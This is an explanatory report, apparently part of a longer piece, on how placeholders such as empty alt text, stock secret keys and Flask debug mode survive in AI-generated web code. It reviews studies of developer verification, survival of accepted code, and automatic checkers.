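In *How Can Copilot Assist in Creating Accessible Websites* (2025), Teran, da Rocha and colleagues studied developers who knew about accessibility and had a checker to guide them. The developers were two of the Brazilian researchers, who separately built the same five-page web application with a GPT-4 version of Copilot and kept diaries of their prompts and its answers. In the first phase they did not mention accessibility to Copilot. They then ran Pa11y, an automatic accessibility checker, and in the second phase used Copilot to fix the faults Pa11y found.

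Copilot again added alt text attributes without being asked. One researcher noted in the diary that this happened whenever a suggestion included an image. Pa11y found 72 other violations after the first phase, 15 in one researcher's version and 57 in the other's, even though both built the same pages with the same tool. The violations included missing page titles, input boxes with no name for a screen reader to read aloud, and text with too little contrast.

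General requests for accessible code did not always work. One researcher asked three times for a page title, citing the guidelines and then the specific rule, before Copilot produced a suitable fix. The prompt that worked quoted Pa11y's error message and asked Copilot to fix it. With this kind of help, the pair fixed 42 of the 72 violations, and the remaining 30 all concerned contrast. (The paper's text gives 32, but its table and other totals give 30.) Copilot could not fix these even when a prompt included the colour to use, and in one case it spoiled colours that had been acceptable. The researchers corrected the contrast by hand, and Pa11y then found no violations.

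These two developers did much better than the 16 participants at completing what Copilot had left undone, but they were experimenters studying accessibility, with as much time as they needed and a list of faults to work through. Alt text was not on the list. Teran and colleagues count Copilot's `alt` attributes as a success because they were present, and they do not report how well the words described the pictures. Automatic checkers accept an empty `alt`, so a placeholder of that kind could have passed through both phases without anyone having a reason to look at it.

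### Would professionals or newer models do better?

The researchers who ran the 16-person study advise caution in applying its results to other developers, since the participants came mostly from one university and the sessions were short. Professionals may check more. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 non-developers, novice developers and professionals who use vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI tool in ordinary language. All three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-generated code, but the professionals verified it more consistently. The paper concludes that people can recognize a problem without having the skill to act on it.

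This gives some reason to expect professionals to leave fewer placeholders. But the survey is self-reported, and someone who tests every feature of a page can still overlook its alt text. The two participants who knew the accessibility guidelines did not ask Copilot to follow them.

Few studies could settle the matter. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviews research published up to November 2025. Of the 33 studies in its main analysis, 21 dealt with missing or vague alt text, more than dealt with any other problem. Only one of the 33 lists software developers or engineers among its participants. Others recruited students, accessibility experts or blind users, and 12 report no participants. The list is incomplete, since no entry matches the 16-person study, but it suggests that researchers have studied what models write far more than what developers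 do with it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 16-person study with a newer assistant. The nearest follow-up, *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026), tested coding agents without any developers. Working from written requests that did not mention accessibility, the agents built 90 websites: 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals with charts. The researchers used three agent programs and four recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max). They ran three automatic accessibility checkers on each site while a script clicked through its pages and filled in its forms.

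None of the 90 sites was fully accessible, and all 90 had text with too little contrast. Three blind testers also tried one site of each type, chosen from those with the highest accessibility scores, and each tester reported two to ten problems per site. Yet 80 of the 90 sites passed every test of whether their features worked. About half of the agents' recorded actions came in the final phase, when they tested what they had built, but none of those actions checked for accessibility, even though accessibility came up in 39 of the 81 runs whose reasoning summaries the researchers could read. Like the students, the agents checked whether the page worked and looked right.

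The results for images are harder to interpret. Of the 21 sites that failed the guideline requiring text alternatives for images and other non-text content, 17 were travel journals, where charts caused most of the failures. Only 4 of the other 60 sites failed. The newer models may have written proper descriptions for their pictures, the sites may have had few pictures that needed one, or the models may have written empty alt text that all three checkers accepted as marking decorative images.

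## How often do placeholders survive, and why do automatic checks miss them?

The number of placeholders left in code that people use depends on how often developers replace them, as well as how often models write them. Suppose a tool leaves the alt text empty on 50 of 100 photographs, and developers fill in 40 of those before publishing, so 10 are published empty. A second tool leaves only 12 empty, but its users fill in none, so all 12 are published. The second tool would score far better in a test of models, yet its users publish more empty descriptions.

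The 16-person study found developers leaving placeholders in place but did not count the placeholders. Larger studies include counts, but most measure either what models write or what remains in published code. Nobody appears to have followed the same placeholders from a model's answer to a finished product.

### Alt text on a million home pages

Every year WebAIM, an American web accessibility organisation, runs its checker WAVE on the home pages of the million most popular websites. According to WebAIM (2025), WAVE examines each page after the browser has run its scripts, so the results include any alt text the scripts add. The survey measures what remains on published pages, whether a person or a program wrote it.

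WebAIM ran the latest scan in February 2026. GitHub, Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*, and Lancaster and Cutmore's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026) quote its figures for images. The table shows these figures alongside those from the year before.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images per home page | 58.6 | 66.6 |
| Images with no `alt` attribute | 18.5% | 16.2% |
| Questionable or repetitive text, among images with alt text | 13.4% | 10.8% |
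| Home pages with at least one image missing its `alt` | 55.5% | 53.1% |

Questionable text includes single words such as "image" or "blank" and file names. Repetitive text duplicates the words beside the image or the alt text of its neighbour. Altogether, more than one image in four had missing or poor alt text in 2026. The percentages improved, but pages also had more images, so the average home page still had about 11 with no `alt` at all. (Lancaster and Cutmore write that this number is still growing, but the percentages work out at 10.8 per page in both years.)

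None of these figures separates AI-written code from human-written code, and one home page may combine a ten-year-old template, generated code and another company's advertisement. Lancaster and Cutmore suspect that AI is making pages less accessible, and WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* reports that errors of all kinds rose from 51 to 56.1 per page. But the share of images without an `alt` attribute fell over the same year. Coding tools could have contributed to that fall, since Copilot consistently added the attribute when Mowar tested it. Better templates would have the same effect, and the survey does not distinguish between the two.

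The figures also leave out `alt=""`, the placeholder that matters most here. Wissiak points out that WebAIM does not count it as missing. If developers replaced every missing attribute with an empty one, WebAIM's figure for missing alt text would drop to zero, but blind visitors would be no better informed.

There are few estimates of how common empty alt text is. *http archive 2025 web almanac*, a short summary of a yearly survey of how people build websites, puts it at about 30%, with another 14% missing the attribute. These are probably percentages of images, although the summary calls them percentages of sites. WebAIM found at least one missing attribute on over half of home pages, far more than 14%, but its figure for the share of images missing the attribute is close to 14%. Many of the empty attributes will be correct, and counting them can't show how many.

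### Why a checker passes empty alt text

W3C's rule for testing images accepts an image if it has a name that a screen reader can speak or if the code marks it as decorative. An empty `alt=""` passes because it marks the image as decorative. A single space, `alt=" "`, fails because browsers trim the space and leave no name, but the attribute isn't empty, so it doesn't mark the image as decorative.

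A pass under this rule means less than many developers probably assume. A page with any failing image does not satisfy the WCAG requirement for text alternatives, but even when every image passes, W3C gives the result as "needs further testing". A checker that shows this result as a green tick leaves out the need for further testing.

Other W3C rules cover the further testing, each for different images. *Image accessible name is descriptive* tests whether alt text describes its picture, and does not apply when the text is empty. *Proposed Image not in the accessibility tree is decorative* covers images that the code hides from screen readers and tests whether they really are decoration, which is what somebody needs to check about the flood photograph. This rule is still a proposal, and applying it takes a person or tool that can look at the picture and knows why it is on the page.

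Guidance for human testers is similar. The U.S. Access Board, the federal agency for accessibility standards, has testers first check whether an image is coded as meaningful or decorative. It warns that this coding could be wrong and requires testers to evaluate every image. Automatic checkers mostly check only the coding. Paxman (2025), in *Halt the fault in your alt*, tells web editors at the University of Waterloo that such checkers are guaranteed to detect only whether the alt attribute is present.

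In its HTML standard, WHATWG advises software that writes web pages to get alt text from users wherever possible. As a last resort, the software can leave the alt attribute empty if it assumes the image is decorative, or omit the attribute if it assumes the image is a key part of the content. A coding assistant that knows only that `photo-17.jpg` illustrates a news story has better grounds for omitting the attribute. But only omission produces an error in the checker, so anyone who wants a clean report has a reason to prefer an empty attribute.

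WHATWG worried that error reports would push toolmakers into inventing descriptions, which it considers worse than omitting them because checkers cannot distinguish phony alt text from correct text. It therefore lets a generator mark an image with the attribute `generator-unable-to-provide-required-alt`. The page still doesn't conform to the standard, but the standard's own checkers ignore the error. A developer could later find every marked image with a text search, whereas an empty `alt` leaves nothing comparable to search for.

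### What GitHub's checker can prove, and what it can only suspect

In 2026 GitHub released an accessibility scanner plugin designed to check the quality of alt text as well as its presence. Five of its rules run by default and use little besides the text. They flag file names, generic words, leftovers such as "TODO", text repeated across neighbouring images, and `alt` attributes that are missing or contain only spaces.

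These faults can be proved without seeing the picture. For example, "photo-17.jpg" does not describe the image in `photo-17.jpg`, whatever it shows. The rule about repetition, however, needs the page's layout. An early version flagged a company logo that appeared in both the header and the footer because the two copies were adjacent in the list of images, so the plugin now measures how far apart images are on the screen.

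GitHub kept the rules narrow on purpose, on the reasoning that teams turn off a checker that raises false alarms. The rule for generic words fires only when the whole text matches an entry on a fixed list. It flags "image" but not "image of the login screen with the SSO button highlighted". The cost is that a great deal of bad alt text gets through. For the flood photograph, the results would be:

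| Alt text in the code | W3C's rule | GitHub's default rules |
|---|---|---|
| No `alt` at all | Fail | Flagged |
| `alt=""` | Pass | Skipped |
| `alt="TODO"` | Pass | Flagged |
| `alt="photo-17.jpg"` | Pass | Flagged |
| `alt="Add your text here"` | Pass | Flagged only if the phrase is on a list |
| `alt="Tourists cross the bridge at sunset"` | Pass | Not flagged |

GitHub offers a sixth rule for the last row, which is off by default. It gives an image-reading model the picture, its alt text, the page title, the nearest heading, any caption and up to 600 characters of surrounding text. The model could well detect that the picture contains flood water and no tourists.

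In early tests, the model's main fault was suggesting new wording for image descriptions that were already good, so it flagged every image and the findings became useless. GitHub now makes it work through four possibilities in a fixed order (the image is decorative, repeats its caption, works as a link or button, or carries information) and stop at the first that fits. It still produces false alarms, and GitHub describes each finding as "a prompt for human attention, not a verdict". The rule also needs roughly one model call per image, or about 67 calls for a home page with the average number of images WebAIM found in 2026. The plugin skips any image that fails to load, for example because it is behind a login, so a page can pass even though the image was never checked.

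Neither the default rules nor the model would find the flood photograph's empty description. The plugin collects only images in the accessibility tree, so it skips those with an empty `alt`. GitHub chose this deliberately, because flagging empty alt text would penalise authors who correctly mark decorative images. If around 30% of images have empty alt text, many of them rightly, flagging every one would produce a lot of false alarms.

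A comment beside the placeholder doesn't help either, because the scanner examines the page as a browser displays it, without the comments in the JavaScript source.

### Stock secret keys

Unlike empty alt text, a stock key is never the right value for a public website, so a checker that recognises it can report it without knowing anything about the site.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied code that people had kept, but the best evidence on keys comes from unedited model output, in *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (Invicti, 2025). A researcher at Invicti, a security company, had language models generate 20,656 complete web applications. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some smaller ones. The prompts asked for applications ready for production, meaning real use, and varied the theme, programming language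 and software components.

Of these applications, 1,182 (5.7%) contained the string `supersecretkey`. Each model also repeated its own set of secrets across unrelated applications. GPT-5's most common secret was `supersecretjwt`. Login pairs such as `admin@example.com` and "password" also recurred. Invicti attributes this repetition to training data full of hard-coded secrets, which are typed directly into the code.

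Many websites rely on a key like this to recognize customers who have logged in. After a customer enters a password, the server gives the customer's browser a token, a short piece of text with the customer's identity and role. The browser sends the token back with each later request, so the customer doesn't have to log in for every page. The token is readable, and the server detects changes to it by adding a signature, which it calculates from the token's contents and a secret key. If someone changes the role from "customer" to "admin", the old signature no longer matches and the server rejects the token.

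The signing method is public, so anyone who knows the key can produce a valid signature for any contents. An attacker with a list of the keys that models tend to write can test each one against a genuine token without contacting the server. If one reproduces the token's signature, the attacker can sign a new token that identifies them as an admin, and the server will accept it. Invicti's researcher did this to one of the generated applications, a restaurant ordering system, and gained access to the page for managing orders and menus.

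General security scanners helped little in Invicti's test. The researcher ran several on the generated applications and checked a few dozen of the most serious warnings by hand, but only a handful were real. The researcher found the stock keys and passwords by reading a few dozen applications closely.

Invicti has since added the known keys to its scanner, which tries them on any token it finds. Like the attack, this works because the models generate the same keys repeatedly. It would not catch a weak key missing from the list, such as the name of the restaurant.

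Invicti sells scanners, and its article advertises these new checks, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But it also reported that the newer models avoided older kinds of security hole much better than the researcher expected, which doesn't obviously help its sales. It published the applications too, so others can repeat the count. The count covers only one string, so the share of applications with any stock key is at least as high and probably higher.

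The 5.7% measures what models write, not how many of those keys would have stayed in the code, because no developer had the chance to replace them. Replacing a key takes seconds for someone who knows it is there, but a person who asked for a whole application in one prompt and can't read the code may not know the key exists.

### Debug mode and error traces

In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) of Carleton University also gave 81 requests for Python code to seven tools: GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini, Perplexity, Phind-70B, Amazon CodeWhisperer and IBM watsonx. These are mostly 2024-era tools, and newer models have replaced several of them. The researchers searched the 567 resulting pieces of code for 12 classes of security weakness, using CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis program, for half the classes and GPT-4o for the other half.

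They found 995 weaknesses. The largest class, with 381 instances (38.3%), was the exposure of sensitive information, and nearly all of it came from settings meant for convenience during development. In 69% of these instances, or about 260, the code switched on debug mode in Flask, a Python toolkit for building web applications. That is nearly one instance for every two pieces of code. In another 29%, the code showed visitors the full text of internal errors, which can include the application's structure and database commands.

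Besides producing error reports, Flask's debug mode provides an interactive console in the browser for inspecting data and running code. On a public server, that console may let a stranger run code. Some of the tools wrote a warning next to the setting, as in this line:

`app.run(debug=True) # Set debug=False for production`

The comment is accurate, and a developer who reads it knows what to do. But the program works without the change, so the developer has to remember it when the program is published, which may be weeks later or someone else's job. Morkonda and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rely on developers remembering. They would have the tool write `False` and put the advice about switching debug mode on in the comment. A developer who forgot would then lose some convenience instead of exposing the server.

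The tools differed enough to show that the habit is avoidable. None of CodeWhisperer's code switched on debug mode, and the researchers think Amazon may have designed it that way. CodeWhisperer also had none of the 82 hard-coded passwords and keys, while Gemini had 24 and watsonx 21. (Many of the 82 were keys that Flask uses to sign login cookies, which brings the same risk as a guessable token key.)

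The percentages don't show how often these weaknesses occur in ordinary programming. The requests came from a collection that other researchers wrote to elicit these weaknesses, and none included a surrounding application. Debug mode is also harmless if the developer is only trying the code out at home, as many people do with a snippet from a chat assistant.

Nobody in the study accepted or published the code, either. Morkonda and colleagues cite reports of real leaks from websites with debug mode on, including one from March 2022 about hundreds of sites. That was before ChatGPT was released, so developers were evidently leaving debug mode on without much help from AI. These reports make it plausible that the default survives in generated code, but they don't show how often.

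Unlike empty alt text, `debug=True` is easy for software to find because it is a fixed piece of text. CodeQL detects it, but somebody has to run such a program and act on the result.

### Comments that admit the work is unfinished

Developers' own comments provide some evidence of what stays in real projects. In *TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) searched public Python and JavaScript projects on GitHub for comments that credit an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They covered November 2022 to July 2025 and found 6,540 different comments. Of these, 96 contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX, which programmers use to flag unfinished or doubtful code. After reading the 96, they removed 15 that were not about AI-assisted work or did not describe a shortcoming. That left 81 cases of self-admitted technical debt, meaning shortcomings that developers acknowledge in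 their own comments.

| What the comment admits | Comments |
|---|---|
| Poor or temporary design | 33 |
| Incomplete code | 17 |
| Missing or unfinished testing | 17 |
| A known fault | 11 |
| Missing or doubtful documentation | 3 |

The 17 comments about incomplete code are the closest to placeholders. In one, a function marked "TODO created by Gemini" only printed "TODO implement me", and somebody had commented out the whole function. According to a comment in the testing group, ChatGPT wrote a skeleton of some tests, but the tests themselves still need writing.

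Other comments show developers keeping code they did not understand. One developer wrote that Copilot had suggested the function and added, "I have no clue what the regex is doing". (A regex is a pattern for searching text.) In 34 of the 81 comments, the developer was unsure about the AI's code but reported no definite fault, and in 22 the developer blamed the AI for a problem. The AI was more helpful in 19, for example by suggesting an improvement the developer had yet to make.

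Testing made up 21% of this debt, which Al Mujahid and Imran compare with 2% in an earlier study of self-admitted debt. Developers may postpone checking AI-generated code more than they postpone checking their own. But some may write "generated by ChatGPT" in a comment because the code is untested, while developers who tested it may have seen no need to mention where it came from. The sample was 81 comments, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

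This study counted comments that were still in public projects when the researchers searched. It does not give a survival rate, because nobody knows how many similar comments developers had already dealt with and deleted. The 81 comments are 1.2% of the comments that mention AI, not 1.2% of AI-generated code. The researchers also removed duplicates, so a thousand files with the same comment would count once.

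The figure is a lower bound on unfinished AI-generated code. The count includes only comments that name an AI tool and contain one of the four words, so it misses a comment like "Add your text here." Many developers also never record that they used AI. Most importantly, developers can admit only what they have noticed, and those who submitted empty descriptions in the 16-person study may not have noticed them.

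### Faults that stayed in real projects

Liu and colleagues searched for commits (saved sets of changes to a project) with a visible sign of AI authorship, such as a coding agent's name in the author field. They found 302,579 such commits by five tools (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) in 6,299 public GitHub projects. Each project had at least 100 stars, which users give to bookmark or like a project.

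For each commit, they ran automatic code checkers on the affected files as they stood before and after the change. They counted any new warning on a line the commit had altered as an issue the commit introduced. They then ran the checkers on the latest version of the project and looked for the same issue in the same surrounding code. This comes closer to measuring survival than any of the other studies, because it starts with generated code that had already been committed to a project.

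About 9% of the AI commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, meaning untidy or fragile code that still runs. Another 6% were correctness issues, which were likely to make the program fail, and 4.7% were security issues. The commits removed slightly more code smells from existing code than they added, but they added more correctness and security issues than they removed.

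The checkers were not designed to detect placeholders, but some of their categories overlap with them. The clearest example is undefined variables, with 23,856 cases, which is the same fault as writing `alt={imgAlt}` without defining `imgAlt`. In an Intel project for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined it. A maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin passed along a variable called `cache` that did not exist, and the fault stayed for 42 days. Both faults cause an error when the line runs, yet they lasted for weeks, presumably because nobody ran those lines or nobody connected the error with its cause.

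Placeholders also overlap with unused variables and inputs, which account for tens of thousands of the study's warnings. A stub that receives a payment and returns `true` without using it would trigger this warning, so an ordinary code checker might catch it by accident. The same warning also covers many harmless leftovers, and the study does not separate the two.

Of the 464,900 issues that the researchers could track, 105,364 were still in the latest version, or 22.7%. The share did not fall steadily with age:

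| Time since the AI commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

It looks as if most issues disappear early and the rest stay, whereas if developers cleared issues at a steady pace, the oldest group should have the fewest left. This is only a guess, because the four groups come from different periods, with different projects and tools.

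The true share could be somewhat higher, because when someone deletes or rewrites a file, the issues in it count as resolved even if nobody had noticed them. The search for commits also covered side branches, which are parallel versions of a project that developers may never merge into the main one. An issue on an abandoned branch would count as resolved although it never reached the finished code. In a hand-checked sample, about 14% of the issues were false alarms, and the method was wrong about whether the issue had survived in about 15% of cases. The study didn't include human commits for comparison, so it can't show whether issues introduced by AI last longer than those introduced by humans.

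The study's 22.7% survival rate can't be assumed to hold for placeholders. The study counted only issues that standard checkers report, so developers on projects that use such a checker get a warning. They get no warning about `alt=""`, or about a payment check that approves everything and has no unused input for a checker to flag, so silent placeholders like these should survive more often. But most of the surviving issues are probably code smells that a developer could see and reasonably leave alone, such as an unused variable. The same developer might immediately fix a visible "PHONE NUMBER HERE".

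## Do developers check a suggestion when they accept it, later, or never?

A placeholder can stay in a project because a developer checked it and thought it was fine, or because nobody checked it. The finished code is the same either way, so researchers have to watch people work to tell which happened. The most detailed study of this kind found that programmers sometimes accepted suggestions before checking them, and often went back to check soon afterwards. It didn't record which suggestions they never went back to check, which would include any forgotten placeholders.

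### How 21 programmers labelled their own work

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied the version of Copilot available in August 2022, which offered only code completion. The paper later appeared at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

Copilot logs when it shows a suggestion and when the programmer accepts or rejects it, but not what the programmer does in between. Two people who each wait five seconds before pressing Tab look identical in the log, even if one was reading the code and the other was thinking about something else. The researchers therefore asked the programmers themselves. They recruited 21 people from their own organisation, from interns to senior engineers, 11 of whom had never used Copilot. Each person spent up to about 20 minutes on a small task, such as filling gaps in a dataset, nearly always in Python. The researchers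 gave the instructions as a picture so that nobody could paste them into the editor as a prompt.

Straight afterwards, each participant watched a recording of the session. Software had divided it into segments, with a new one starting whenever Copilot showed a suggestion or the programmer responded to one. The participant gave each segment one of 12 labels, which the paper calls states. They included writing new code, testing, waiting for a suggestion, and "prompt crafting", which means writing a comment or some code to get a particular suggestion. Two of the labels concern checking:

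- "Thinking/verifying suggestion" means actively thinking about a suggestion or checking it, before or after accepting it.
- "Deferring thought for later" means accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it, while planning to verify it afterwards.

The participants saw about a thousand suggestions and accepted 34% of them, though individual acceptance rates ranged from 14% to 61%. On average, they spent 22.4% of the session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. They were not generally careless, at least while a researcher was recording them.

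### Accepting now and checking later

The participants labelled 61 segments as deferrals, in which they postponed checking a suggestion. They accepted roughly 350 suggestions in total, so they postponed the check for up to about one in six. The 98% acceptance rate during deferrals is less informative, because it follows almost by definition from the label, which describes a programmer who accepts the suggestion.

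Mozannar and colleagues give two sensible reasons for accepting a suggestion before checking it. Copilot displayed its suggestions in grey, and accepting one made the editor show it in the usual colours, which make code easier to read. Copilot also often suggested one line at a time, and a line may make little sense until the next one arrives. In the paper's example, Copilot is writing code for a statistical method and suggests a line that uses a function called `cost`, which it writes only a few lines later. A programmer who checked the first line on its own would find an apparent error, so it is reasonable to accept several lines and judge them together. The drawback is that the programmer cannot tell from the first line whether Copilot will go on to write the missing function.

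When programmers accepted a suggestion and deferred checking it, they went straight on to verify it 53.2% of the time. Including this later checking raises the average time spent verifying a deferred suggestion from about 3 seconds to 15. Programmers also returned to 19% of the suggestions they had already verified before accepting. A tool that stops timing when the developer presses Tab will therefore miss a lot of checking.

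Programmers edited suggestions with a probability of 0.53 when they had deferred checking them, compared with 0.18 when they had verified them first. Editing a suggestion requires going back to it, so this is good evidence that many programmers did return. It doesn't show that they checked everything, since someone could correct a function's name and leave the stock password on the next line. Part of the gap probably also arises because programmers who read a suggestion first can reject it if it needs a lot of work, so the ones they accept need fewer edits.

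### What the labels could not record

Mozannar and colleagues did not track what eventually happened to each deferred suggestion, so their results don't show how many of the other 46.8% were never checked. Someone who accepted four lines in a row might have labelled each one as a deferral and then checked them all together, in which case only the last deferral would lead straight to verification. Others may have tested the program, which had its own label, and some may never have looked again.

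The labels also made neglect hard to record, because "deferring thought" requires a plan to verify and none of the 12 labels describes accepting code without one. A participant who had pressed Tab without reading would have had to choose something close, such as "not thinking", which also covered being away from the keyboard. Participants could type their own label, but they did so only three times, never to report an unchecked suggestion. They may also have been reluctant to tell a researcher from their own organisation that they had never meant to check. They labelled the recording after finishing the task, so they already knew which suggestions they had gone back to, and this could have influenced what they remembered planning.

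The tasks took 12 minutes on average, too short to include changes that can wait until publication, such as switching off `debug=True`. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not capture longer-term problems, such as security holes in accepted code. The study's programmers were also reminded to check what they had accepted, because the next line soon appeared below it or the program failed when they ran it. A real project may lack such reminders, for example when an image description is left empty.

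### Going faster and exploring

How carefully programmers check a suggestion also depends on whether they already know what they want to write. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people, 15 of them from universities, use Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes while talking about what they were doing. After comparing their findings with five livestreams by other programmers, they concluded that people switch during a task between two ways of using Copilot, which they call acceleration and exploration.

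In acceleration, the programmer knows what to write and uses Copilot to type it faster. The programmer glances at the suggestion to see whether it has the expected function names or kind of loop, which Barke and colleagues call "pattern matching". This is good at catching code with the wrong structure. For example, one participant who wanted a recursive function immediately rejected a suggestion that used a loop.

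Pattern matching is probably much worse at catching a wrong value. The line `<img src="photo-17.jpg" alt="">` has all the parts a web developer expects, in a normal order. Another participant accepted a call to a function named `handshake()`, checked whether it existed, and changed it to the real name, `do_dh_handshake()`. Checking whether a name exists would also catch an undefined `imgAlt`, but an empty string contains no name to look up.

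In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot for ideas. The participants spent 249 minutes in this mode and 105 in acceleration. When exploring, they checked suggestions more deliberately, by reading the code line by line, running it or consulting documentation. These checks ought to reveal more placeholders.

But people who were exploring also accepted code they knew was unfinished. One accepted a 40-line block because it was "close enough" to modify, and kept another passage for a later stage of the work. Programmers have to edit such code later, and they don't always finish. One of the livestreamers was baffled by a bug caused by Copilot code they had forgotten to delete.

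Programmers exploring unfamiliar code may also lack the knowledge to judge it. One participant had never used a networking library but felt confident about one of its functions because it appeared in several of Copilot's suggestions. Repetition shows only what the model tends to write, and models also repeat `supersecretkey` across unrelated applications.

Some participants relied on software to check suggestions. One, writing in Rust, never ran the program and trusted a tool that reports errors such as a number where the code needs text. An empty description is still text, so a tool like this would accept it. Participants ran their code most often in a task that drew a chart, perhaps because visual output is easy and exciting to inspect.

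The 16 people in the accessibility study seem to have worked in both modes, but they still submitted empty alt text. Developers may check more slowly when exploring, but they have to know what to look for.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of approval

The simplest measure of a completion tool is its acceptance rate, the share of its suggestions that developers accept. It is easy to log, and researchers sometimes treat it as a measure of trust. *On the need to rethink trust in AI assistants for software development*, a 2025 critical review, argues that acceptance alone does not capture what trust involves.

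Suppose Copilot shows two developers the same ten suggestions. The first accepts all ten to read them with syntax highlighting, then deletes six. The second reads them as grey preview text and accepts four. Their acceptance rates are 100% and 40%, although both keep the same four suggestions.

The acceptance rate can also be misleadingly low. Copilot counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer simply keeps typing. Mozannar and colleagues' participants accepted only about 11% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing a prompt, possibly because the suggestions interrupted them before they had finished it. Those rejections are weak evidence of the code's quality.

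Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions survive in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes. In the example, the count would be four for each developer.

*Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development* (Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that developers often change their minds about whether to trust a suggestion. The researchers surveyed 29 developers and then observed 10 at work, and found that developers kept "only 52% of original suggestions". This presumably means 52% of the suggestions they first accepted, in which case it can't be compared with the 34% in the earlier study, which is a share of all the suggestions shown. Ten people are also too few for a precise estimate.

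Sabouri and colleagues found that developers most often judged a suggestion by whether they could understand it and whether it seemed correct. Many placeholders meet both criteria. For example, anyone who knows Flask understands `debug=True`, and the program runs as expected with it set.

### How much accepted code survives

Recent studies have followed accepted code for longer. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) tracked 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers who used a VS Code extension with models from 2024 and early 2025. The developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. By the end of the tracking, most completions were either gone entirely or still had their original code intact. Because the researchers set out to collect edits, completions that nobody touched are probably underrepresented.

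About 10% of the edits were what Liang and colleagues call customizing, or changing names or values without changing what the code does. Replacing a stock key, such as the `sk-1234` in one of the paper's examples, would belong in this group. These edits came 49 minutes after acceptance on average, compared with 24 minutes for removals. A survival measure taken after ten minutes would therefore count as kept many values that developers would replace within the hour. A few very late edits may have inflated the average, since the researchers followed at least one completion for over nine months. Because the 10% is a share of edits, it doesn't show what proportion of placeholders developers replaced.

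*Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) used Google's logs to study a tool that changes selected code in response to a short written request. Among cases where developers accepted a change and then did something in the same part of the code within ten minutes, their next action there was deleting something in 32.9% and typing in 28.7%. Liang and colleagues cite this as developers editing the code 62% of the time after accepting, but the data exclude any change that a developer accepted and never looked at again.

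*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) reanalysed recordings from earlier experiments to compare code with prose. Of 452 accepted code completions, 13.7% were still intact at the end of the task, and programmers had discarded 62.2%. Writers who used GPT-3 for stories and essays kept 92.8% of the characters it contributed. Davalos and Zhang suggest that running code forces programmers to deal with its faults, while nothing similar happens with prose. They also warn that the two groups differed in many other ways, and they measured whole passages of code but individual characters of prose.

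If their explanation is right, alt text should survive more like prose than like code, because running the page does not test it. The high turnover of code is therefore little reason to think that developers revise image descriptions. The measure of code survival was also too coarse to detect whether they do, because it compared stretches of 20 characters and `alt=""` has six. If a developer rewrote nearly everything around an empty description, the passage would count as heavily changed even with the placeholder still in it.

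*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) reports that participants eventually changed 74% of the generated code they had committed. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) measured how much agent-written code reached a commit in almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions. The share was 59.4% overall, 65% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code, and 55.9% where the developer and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues caution that the share could be higher in the first group because the agents' code suited the task better, or because the developers examined it less.

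The same doubt applies to survival over any period, because a value that nobody has looked at is at least as likely to survive as one that a developer has checked. Survival is still a better measure of approval than acceptance, since it leaves out suggestions that developers tried and threw away. To separate neglect from approval, researchers would have to record whether developers checked each suggestion when they accepted it, then follow the unchecked ones until the code was in use. None of these studies did both.

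## Does relying on code suggestions lead to worse code?

Unchecked code can still be better than what the developer would have written alone, so researchers have to give the same tasks to people with and without a coding tool to find out whether it makes code worse. The 16-person accessibility study did this, but its groups were too small to give a clear answer. The larger experiments are mostly about security. They are a useful comparison because security holes, like empty image descriptions, often cause no error when the code runs.

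### Two early experiments on security

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without one. Those with the assistant typed requests in a separate window and copied over any answers they wanted. Everyone could search the web and knew that the tasks concerned security. The researchers then judged by hand whether each solution worked and whether it was secure.

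| Task | Fully secure with the assistant | Fully secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

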